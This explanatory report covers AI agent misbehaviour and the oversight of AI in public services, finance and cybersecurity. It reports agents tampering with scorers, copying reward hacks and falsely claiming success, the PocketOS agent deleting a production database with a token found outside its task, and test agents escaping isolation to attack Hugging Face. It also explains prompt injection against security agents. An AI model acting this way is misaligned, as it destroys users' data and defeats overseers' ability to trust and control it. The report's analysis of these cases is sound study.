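Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and counted several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The estimates are too imprecise for small differences between models to mean much. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

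A score on 25 scenarios does not predict how an agent will behave at a particular company. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and some merged changes into the main code without authorisation.

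Cheating can also spread when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's submission. After seeing a cheat that the team had accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Repositories usually keep rejected pull requests where other agents can read them, so later agents may copy a cheat even after a reviewer has caught it.

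In July 2026 this kind of behaviour damaged a real company. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated while taking a cybersecurity test, but they found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

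### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can also do serious damage during an ordinary repair. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two published accounts agree on the main events: *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, which hosted the database.

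The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a login credential did not match what the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

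The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the host instructions, to delete the volume that held the production database. The API did so without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds, according to Crane. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

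The agent contributed to the incident by treating deletion as a repair, using a credential it had not been given for the task, and going ahead without checking what the volume contained or asking anyone. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what produced the command, because the model generated it afterwards. The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, but that rule bans destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, and does not mention storage volumes.

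The faults in permissions and backups were separate, and a faulty script or a careless employee with the same token could have caused the same loss. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Crane says that the backups were stored in the volume itself, but Abdelwahab says that the API command only made them look unavailable and that Railway kept further copies elsewhere.

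Railway had already seen the danger of immediate deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and an employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the 48-hour delay now also covered the API. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane could have reversed the deletion the same afternoon.

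METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. The list cannot show how common such cases are, because it leaves out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Code review could not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent never opened a pull request. It used a token that worked on the live service, so its command ran without review. The GDS guidance rules out this arrangement by barring production secrets from development environments and treating direct access to production as an unacceptable risk.

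## What happens when AI answers the public and decides cases?

A model that answers customers or decides their cases produces new output each time, unlike a program that a team has tested before release. This output takes effect immediately unless a person or another program holds it back. The harm from a mistake depends largely on the system's role.

Suppose the shop's system misreads the returns policy. If it only gives information, it tells a customer that the water bottle cannot be returned, and the customer can still check the policy or ask somebody. If it makes recommendations, it advises a clerk to refuse the return, and the clerk can disagree. If it makes decisions, it refuses the return, and the customer must work out how to challenge the refusal. If it acts on an account, it may send $54.04 to the wrong card, and the shop has to recover the money. The harm does not always increase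 in this order, since wrong information about tax can cost someone far more than a wrong refund.

*The Mills Review* was written for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers. It describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### Giving information: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system first blocks inappropriate questions and sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. For questions of the last type, it searches GOV.UK for passages similar in meaning to the question, and a Claude model writes a reply based on them. A filter then checks the reply before the user sees it.

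The chatbot opened quietly to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so most had not yet tried it.

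The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the chatbot's answers were accurate, up from 76 percent in the earliest tests. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88 percent of in-scope questions. If all of the first 15,000 questions had been in scope, these rates would imply about 13,200 answers, about 1,300 of them inaccurate.

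The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group also tested the chatbot and found it less reliable on tax. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives examples from the test but no error rate. The chatbot correctly explained when somebody with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. But when a tester asked whether giving a house to a sister would create a capital gains tax bill, it said no. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may well be a bill. The chatbot also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they would not have to repay their winter fuel payment, although this depends on total taxable income. It linked to the relevant guidance further down, but a user who read only the first sentence could have been misinformed. An average across all topics can hide poor results on one of them, and tax was among the three most popular subjects after the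 quiet launch.

No human adviser takes part in the conversation. Some people in the pilots wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their records, and GDS is working on a way to hand users over to a person. For now, experts read conversation logs afterwards, and automated monitoring flags possible problems for review. A correction then helps the next person who asks, but not someone who has already acted on a wrong answer. Taxpayers also remain responsible for getting their tax right, although in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed.

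The benefits are real but less precisely measured. The chatbot answers in 10.7 seconds on average, at any hour, and some participants said it had saved them a call to a government helpline. On questions about government, it scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants, which many people would otherwise ask. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73 percent found it useful and 64 percent were satisfied, but the study analysed only 45 responses, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. Comparing the chatbot with helpline staff on the same questions would better measure what the public gains.

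### Recommending: suggested replies for support staff

When an AI system makes recommendations, a person decides what to do with them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an assistant based on a language model. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers chose whether to send them. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

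This is good evidence of a benefit when a person is involved in every reply. But it measures the worker and the assistant together, so it cannot show how often the suggestions were wrong. If the same suggestions went straight to customers, the service would have a different error rate.

### Deciding and acting: British finance

The best figures on how much freedom organisations give AI agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, run with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

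According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80 percent of those 105 firms used agents to support decisions. Forty-six percent had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that worked with human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. Firms could report more than one arrangement.

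Few firms let agents deal directly with customers' money. Sixteen percent used them for automated messages to customers, and firms' plans for the coming year would raise that to 34 percent. No more than 9 percent used or planned to use agents for sensitive jobs such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were all preparing trials with retail customers in December 2025. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the new risks came mainly from how quickly agents can act.

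The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI instead of firms. It found some automated decision-making in 55 percent of uses and fully autonomous decisions in 2 percent. The 2 percent reported in 2026 is a share of firms, and a single firm may have hundreds of uses, so comparing the two figures does not show whether anything has changed. Both figures measure how much freedom firms report giving their systems, not how often those systems get a customer's case wrong.

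The technology has changed more clearly. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, at 32 percent of uses. It combines many small decision trees and, once trained, normally gives the same score for the same data. Foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) accounted for 17 percent. By 2026 generative AI made up 56 percent of reported systems. The categories and responding firms differ between the two surveys, but the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it. Generative AI's output normally varies between runs, which was a minor concern for much of the older technology.

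Firms also understand the AI systems they buy much less well than those they build. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of bought-in systems, against 77 percent for systems they had built themselves. For bought-in systems, 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In 2024, when the survey covered all of a firm's AI together, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood it, which the Bank attributed largely to bought-in models.

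This gap matters most for the systems with the greatest effect. Third parties supplied 53 percent of the systems that firms rated highly important in 2026, up from 35 percent two years earlier. A contract may settle who pays for a mistake, but staff cannot use it to explain to a customer why the system refused a loan. Monitoring could make up for some of the missing knowledge. In the full survey, 94 percent of firms had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported monitoring continuously.

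### Same facts, different answers

A system that varies between runs may treat two people with the same facts differently. Suppose a public body uses a model to decide who is eligible for a grant, and the model approves a certain borderline application in 80 percent of runs. If two people submit that same application, the chance that the first succeeds and the second fails is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chance of the reverse is the same, so the two get different answers 32 percent of the time. In general, if the model approves a case with probability p, two identical applications get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). This peaks at 50 percent when p is 0.5 and falls to about 2 percent when p is 0.99.

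Overall statistics can make the problem look small. Suppose the body receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 are borderline in this way and the rest get the same answer every time. The model would approve about 400 of the 500 and refuse about 100 that are equally strong. If staff ran the whole caseload again, about 160 decisions would change, or 1.6 percent. The two runs would agree on 98.4 percent of applications, even though chance would decide the outcome for the 500 borderline applicants. The 1.6 percent is invented, but server load alone changed a similar share of final answers in the maths test by Xin and colleagues.

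As with the shop's goodwill credits, checking each decision separately may not reveal the problem. The lottery also favours people who persist. An applicant who can reapply after a refusal has a 96 percent chance of succeeding within two attempts and more than 99 percent within three. People who accept the first answer, perhaps because they are ill or find forms difficult, have only an 80 percent chance.

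Human decision-makers can be far less consistent than this. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often American officials and judges granted asylum. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. If the two judges heard similar cases, two identical applicants, one before each judge, would have received different decisions about 84 percent of the time. These judges were the extremes within one court, so the typical gap was smaller, but the example shows why a public body should compare a model with its actual caseworkers rather than with perfect consistency.

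A severe judge is consistently severe, so researchers could find the pattern by comparing grant rates. The model in the example instead gives every borderline applicant the same 80 percent chance. Some people may find that fairer than an outcome that depends on the judge. Others will object that nobody chose to hold a lottery and that the refused applicants do not know they lost one. A model can also have a consistent bias. If it undervalues irregular income, it does so in every office that uses it, whereas an unusual judge affects only the people who come before that judge.

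Organisations can reduce the variation by running the model several times and taking the majority result. With five independent runs, the body would approve the borderline application 94 percent of the time, and two identical applicants would get different answers 11 percent of the time instead of 32 percent. This does not help when the chance of approval is 50 percent, because the majority result is then as random as a single run.

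It may be better to send a case to a caseworker when repeated runs disagree. If the model decides a case the same way 80 percent of the time, five runs all agree only about a third of the time, so a caseworker would see roughly 335 of the 500 borderline applications and none of the stable ones. This takes five times as much computing and doesn't catch cases the model gets wrong every time.

### Explaining, reproducing and correcting decisions

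Applicants who are refused usually want to know why. A language model can write a plausible reason, but that reason is no better as evidence of why the model decided as it did than the PocketOS agent's account of its deletion. Even an accurate reason explains little in a borderline case. Suppose the refusal letter cites irregular income. The applicant's income may be irregular, but the same model approves the same income in four runs out of five, so only chance separated this applicant from a successful one.

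In 2024, 81 percent of the financial firms that used AI had some method of explaining their models' results. The most popular methods estimate how much each input, such as income or missed payments, contributes to a prediction. These methods suit models that take a fixed list of inputs, but they are much harder to apply to a language model reading a case file of letters and notes, because its inputs are thousands of words whose meanings depend on one another.

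If an appeals officer reruns a refused application and the model approves it, this does not show that the original decision was a mistake, because approval was always the more likely result. A body that handled appeals only by rerunning the model would overturn about four out of five refusals of this kind without anyone finding an error. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the officer cannot even rerun it. A person can review the evidence afresh without reproducing the first decision, and data protection law entitles some people to such a review. But someone investigating why the system failed needs a record of the application, the instructions, any documents the system retrieved, the model version and the output.

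Finding everyone affected by a fault is harder still. After correcting a rule-based program, engineers can rerun all the old cases, and every result that changes was wrong because of the fault. Suppose instead that a fault in the grant model led it to refuse 100 people outside the borderline group. If engineers reran the 10,000 applications on the repaired system, they would see about 260 changes, including the 100 wrongful refusals and the 160 results that would have changed anyway. They could not tell from the list alone which were which. They could separate them by running both versions repeatedly, but only if the body still had the faulty one.

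The people affected may not come forward either, since a wrongful refusal can look like a correct one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance raises similar concerns in its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which collected views from 628 financial institutions, AI suppliers and regulators. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the report in *An eye on AI in financial services*, quotes its warning that errors become harder to detect, and may spread, as decisions become more automated.

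### What the audit office asks organisations to check

The National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending for the British Parliament. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI*, published in May 2026, gives the audit committees of public bodies questions to put to managers. Several apply directly to casework. Committees should ask whether somebody is clearly accountable for the safe and effective use of AI, including AI that comes as part of a bought-in product. They should also ask whether the organisation has documented principles on transparency and traceability, and whether it has measures to keep systems effective over time. Other questions cover the quality and legal basis of the data, over-reliance on automation, and the loss of staff who know how the work was done before.

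The guide pays particular attention to how pilots become live services. It says committees should ask how managers will use evidence to decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot, and how they measure success. The NAO warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. In the grant example, this could happen if caseworkers stopped disagreeing with a model on trial as their adviser, so that it gradually came to make the decisions.

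The NAO also finds that large financial savings from AI "are not yet borne out by real world experience" in government or business. Speeding up one step does not speed up the whole process if cases then wait for an approval, and a few minutes saved here and there rarely add up to useful time. Easier access can also bring in more applications, including more poor-quality ones, so the guide includes a question for committees about whether the organisation is monitoring for a rise in workload caused by other people's use of AI.

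The guide has no question about whether the same case would get the same answer twice. Its questions about bias come closest, but a model can be free of bias against any group and still decide borderline cases by chance. GDS lists consistent answers among its six criteria for GOV.UK Chat, where an inconsistency might confuse a user. There is a stronger reason to check consistency when the system makes decisions about somebody's money. An audit committee could ask managers to run a sample of past cases through the system several times and report how many outcomes changed.

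## What changes when AI is used to secure services?

Security gives organisations their strongest reason to let AI act before a person approves the action, because a company under attack may have only hours before the attacker copies its data. An applicant who is wrongly refused a grant, by contrast, can appeal weeks later. Security work also exposes the AI to people who are trying to mislead it.

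### Sorting alerts

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for signs of attack. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and most alerts are harmless. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month study of a university's centre, describes how first-line analysts gather evidence from logs, decide whether to close the alert or escalate it for deeper investigation, and record the result. They also need to know the organisation's systems and users, and which alerts recur.

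*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that security analysts can face tens of thousands of alerts a day. Twenty analysts sharing 10,000 alerts over an eight-hour shift would have about 58 seconds for each. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that language-model systems take three to five seconds per alert. An organisation can also run many copies of these systems at once.

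Accuracy depends heavily on how the system is designed. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity that included a multi-stage attack, and gave AI systems 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack. Each system had to search the logs and close or escalate each alert. Five standard designs, including one that ran several investigations and took the majority decision, all used the same model and missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts.

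The systems often treated a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that that search found nothing. Having the model review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors.

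The researchers then built a system in which one agent commits to a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 percent) and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people. At these rates, analysts would receive about 230 alerts, only about 12 of them harmless. But 220 of the attack alerts came from an early, noisy stage in which the attacker was probing a website for weaknesses. The test therefore gives little information about how well the system would notice an intruder already inside.

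An AI system can also miss attacks despite high overall accuracy. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted two sets of alerts with 98 and 97.1 percent accuracy. The second set contained 30 harmless alerts and five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of the five.

### Investigating and containing an attack

After an attack, investigators have to work out what the intruder did and which systems they reached. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to investigate the attack by OpenAI's escaped test agents in July. A language model that sorts the company's security data helped detect the attack. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours. They say this would usually take days.

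The company first tried commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. It now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) measures the accuracy of an investigating agent. The agent detected 97.1 percent of real threats, missing 14 of 475, while experienced analysts typically detect 85 to 90 percent under time pressure. It correctly cleared 73.4 percent of harmless alerts, wrongly flagging 85 of 319, while analysts usually clear 70 to 80 percent. The human figures come from general operational data, so the comparison is rough. Across ten runs, the results had standard deviations of one to three percentage points.

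Containment means limiting how far an attack can spread, for example by isolating a machine, suspending an account or cancelling a stolen password. Software can do this in seconds, while how quickly people respond depends on whether anyone is on duty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Containment requires more than sorting alerts accurately, because a defensive agent can recognise an attack correctly and still isolate the wrong machine.

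### Finding and repairing flaws

To repair a software flaw, somebody has to find it, write and test a patch, and install the patch on every affected machine. Coding agents can help with each step, but the results need the same review and testing as any other AI-written code.

The time available for that review is shrinking, because a published patch reveals the flaw it fixes. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on 21 October 2026, and that hundreds of supposed methods of attack appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The August count is only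 one month's figure, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found. Even so, spending two weeks testing a patch is now riskier for a shop than it used to be, but letting an agent install patches immediately may break the shop's service.

### Act now or wait for approval?

Containment involves a similar choice. Waiting for approval may let an attack finish, while acting without approval may shut down a healthy service. Suppose an agent flags an attack on the online shop's order server. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, q the chance that a real attack succeeds while the shop waits for approval, D the damage if it does, and H the cost of isolating a healthy server. If isolation always stops an attack and the person who reviews the case is always right, the expected costs are:

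- acting now: (1 − p) × H
- waiting: p × q × D

Acting is cheaper on average than waiting when p, the probability that an attack is under way, is greater than H / (H + qD). If a needless shutdown costs $20,000 (H), a successful attack costs $500,000 (D), and an attack has a 30 percent chance of succeeding during an hour's wait (q), the shop should act when p is above about 12 percent.

Even a good agent may not reach that threshold. Suppose it has the error rates from SIR-Bench and one alert in 100 is real. Out of 10,000 alerts, it would flag about 97 of the 100 real attacks and 2,640 of the 9,900 harmless alerts. Only 3.5 percent of the alerts it flagged would be real attacks, so the shop should wait. The table shows how other assumptions change the answer.

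| Assumptions | Chance that a flagged attack is real | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alert in 100 is real | 3.5% | $19,300 | **$5,300** |
| 1 alert in 10 is real | 29% | **$14,200** | $43,200 |
| 1 in 100 is real, but the agent flags only 1.2% of harmless alerts | 45% | **$11,000** | $67,400 |
| 1 in 100 is real, but the agent only suspends one login, which costs $200 if it is wrong | 3.5% | **$190** | $5,300 |
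| 1 in 10 is real, but a person responds within minutes, so q is only 2% | 29% | $14,200 | **$2,900** |

The 1.2 percent is roughly the rate that Tsegai and colleagues' system achieved on its own set of alerts. Acting immediately can therefore be justified if the agent is better, or if the same agent takes a smaller, less disruptive action. If people respond faster, waiting can become the better choice again.

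Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer missed 12.5 percent of real attacks and isolated a quarter of healthy servers, both near the middle of the human ranges above, waiting would cost about $11,700 when one alert in 100 is real, which is still less than acting. A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it treats each alert separately. A faulty agent might isolate every server at once, and an attacker might trigger false alarms to make the shop shut itself down.

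### Attacks run largely by AI

The value of q depends on how fast attackers work, and AI has made some of them much faster. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of intrusions succeeded.

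AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the attackers' tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The attackers needed human review because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

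*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google had still not widely observed mass attacks run entirely by agents. By September, the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker covered in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI stole. In one case, attackers used one stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes criminals who completed a mass campaign in six hours. In October, *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that one criminal had used agents to attack more than 100 companies.

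On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack by criminals or spies to run from start to finish without human direction. Otto writes that the attackers, who appear to be Russian speakers, targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July had also run without human direction, but nobody had told the AI agents to attack the company.

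There are good reasons to be sceptical of these accounts, many of which come from companies that sell AI, security products or both. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) uses the November findings to promote the company's own AI defences. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable, not as typical. The 2025 campaign relied mostly on standard open-source tools and breached only a few of its targets. Automated attacks also tend to leave obvious traces, which should make them easier to detect. As late as October 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) described hackers as "AI agent babysitters", which implies that they were still supervising the agents.

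These objections weaken claims about the attackers' skill more than claims about their speed and reach. An attacker who can try hundreds of organisations with little effort needs only a few successes, and obvious traces help only if somebody looks at them in time. Hugging Face's account also comes from a victim, although a victim has its own reasons to describe an attacker as formidable.

### The defending agent as a target

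Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an AI system reads. A language model receives its owner's instructions and this outside material as one sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow its owner's instructions, but no fixed rule in the model separates them from the outside material. A customer of the online shop might add a line to a refund request stating that Finance has already approved the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware.

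Any service that lets an agent read messages from outsiders is vulnerable to prompt injection, but the problem is severe for security agents because attackers write much of what those agents read. Variation between runs also helps the attacker. If an injection works one time in 100, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The agencies recommend filtering inputs but expect this to reduce the risk only partly. Anthropic's September report lists prompt injection of AI systems among the methods that opportunistic criminals use.

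An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Most of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested usually closed an attack alert when their searches found nothing. An intruder who deleted the right logs could therefore make such a system more likely to dismiss the attack.

### The six agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published their guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. They divide the risks into five groups:

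- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, so an attacker who takes control of it gains that access too.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, a system checks permissions only when it starts and keeps relying on them after circumstances change.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, such as disabling security updates because restarting would reduce the time a system is available.
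- **Structure:** an error or a compromised part spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

One example combines excessive access with unsafe behaviour. An organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. This destroys evidence that investigators might need.

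The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They want a person to approve any request to delete logs and any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of the defensive work described above, because security logs are sensitive and isolating a server is risky. The guidance covers the dangers of adopting agents but does not estimate the harm from a slower defence. It also predates Google's November report and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, by contrast, urges security teams to experiment with using AI to sort alerts, detect threats and respond to incidents, although it also sells the models they would use.

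The agencies' own method of classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility could reconcile the two positions. An agent could suspend a single login for an hour without approval, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. Isolating the order server would normally need approval. Closing an alert deserves more caution than it seems to, because nobody may look at it again. An organisation could let the agent escalate alerts freely and have people check a sample of those it closes.

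Requiring human approval also delays the defence less than the speed of AI suggests. An attack that takes three hours leaves time for a person to approve a shutdown, provided that the system detects it early and somebody is on call. Faster attacks would weaken this argument, but they would not justify letting a patching agent delete firewall logs without approval. Stopping an attack does not require deleting the evidence, so making the agent wait before deleting logs would barely hinder the defence.

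## When does the volume of work outrun human reviewers?

The volume of work outruns human reviewers when cases arrive faster than staff can read them. A person on call can approve one server shutdown in time, but people who must approve everything a busy agent does fall behind, even if they are alert, competent and always right. Review can also fail at lower volumes if decisions come too late to prevent harm.

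### How many reviewers?

Suppose a large retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. The reviews take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, which is a day's work for 42 people who review for a full eight-hour shift. If breaks and meetings leave each person six hours a day for reviewing, the retailer needs 56 people. If it also operates seven days a week and its staff work five, it needs 78.

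Two minutes may be enough to compare a refund with the order record, but reviewing a change to a program takes longer. At ten minutes per review, the same number of reviews would need more than 200 reviewers instead of the original 42.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) point out in *Queue & AI* that mistakes reviewers miss return later as complaints and repairs, often to the same team. If 1 percent of the retailer's actions came back and each took 30 minutes to fix, the team would need six more people. AI therefore relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time needed to do the work by hand.

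An organisation may also have little control over how much work arrives. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of work stays above what reviewers can handle, and that this is likely where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easy to produce. A public body that awards grants is in this position, because its budget limits the number of caseworkers but not the number of applications.

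### How long does a case wait?

Having enough staff on average does not guarantee prompt decisions. The simplest formula for a queue with one reviewer is

average time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour when there is always another case waiting. The result is in hours and includes both the wait and the review.

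A reviewer who takes two minutes per case can handle 30 an hour. If 24 arrive each hour, the average case is finished 10 minutes after it arrives, with eight of those minutes spent waiting. If 29 arrive, the average rises to an hour, even though the reviewer still has slightly more time than the work requires. At 30 or more, the queue and the average delay keep growing.

The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that both rates stay constant long enough for the average to settle. Delays will be shorter than the formula gives if a reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue, and longer if agents produce work in bursts.

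The spread of review times matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula that allows for any spread. Suppose 95 percent of cases take one minute to review and 5 percent take 21 minutes. The average is still two minutes, but with 24 arrivals an hour the average time in the system rises from 10 minutes to 25, because one difficult case delays every case behind it.

Sharing a queue greatly reduces delays. The retailer's 42 reviewers can handle 1,260 cases an hour, and 1,250 arrive. If each reviewer had a separate queue, the average case would take more than four hours to clear. With one shared queue, it would take about eight minutes, because a reviewer becomes free roughly every three seconds. But if one reviewer calls in sick, capacity falls to 1,230 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 20 cases an hour.

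Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the action. Besanson (2026) concludes in *SARC* that review is ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the organisation can still undo the action, even when the reviewers are keeping up with their work. In one of his examples, an agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager's approval, and the system refuses any order that nobody has answered by then.

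Many cases can exceed the time limit even when the average is within it. In the simple queue, the share of cases that take longer than t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). With 24 arrivals an hour, the average is ten minutes, but 37 percent of cases take longer. To decide 95 percent of cases within ten minutes, the reviewer could accept only about 12 an hour and would be idle 60 percent of the time. An organisation trying to save money will be tempted to fill the idle time with more cases, which will bring back the delays.

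Long queues also give reviewers a reason to check less. Each minute spent on one case delays every case behind it, so in Bartolucci and Vivo's model the best policy for a congested team is to let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real teams, but it doesn't depend on reviewers being lazy or losing concentration.

### What spot checks catch

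An organisation that cannot afford 42 reviewers might check a random sample instead. Two percent of 10,000 actions is 200, which one person can review in under seven hours. The chance of catching a particular harmful action is

share of actions sampled × chance that the reviewer recognises the harm

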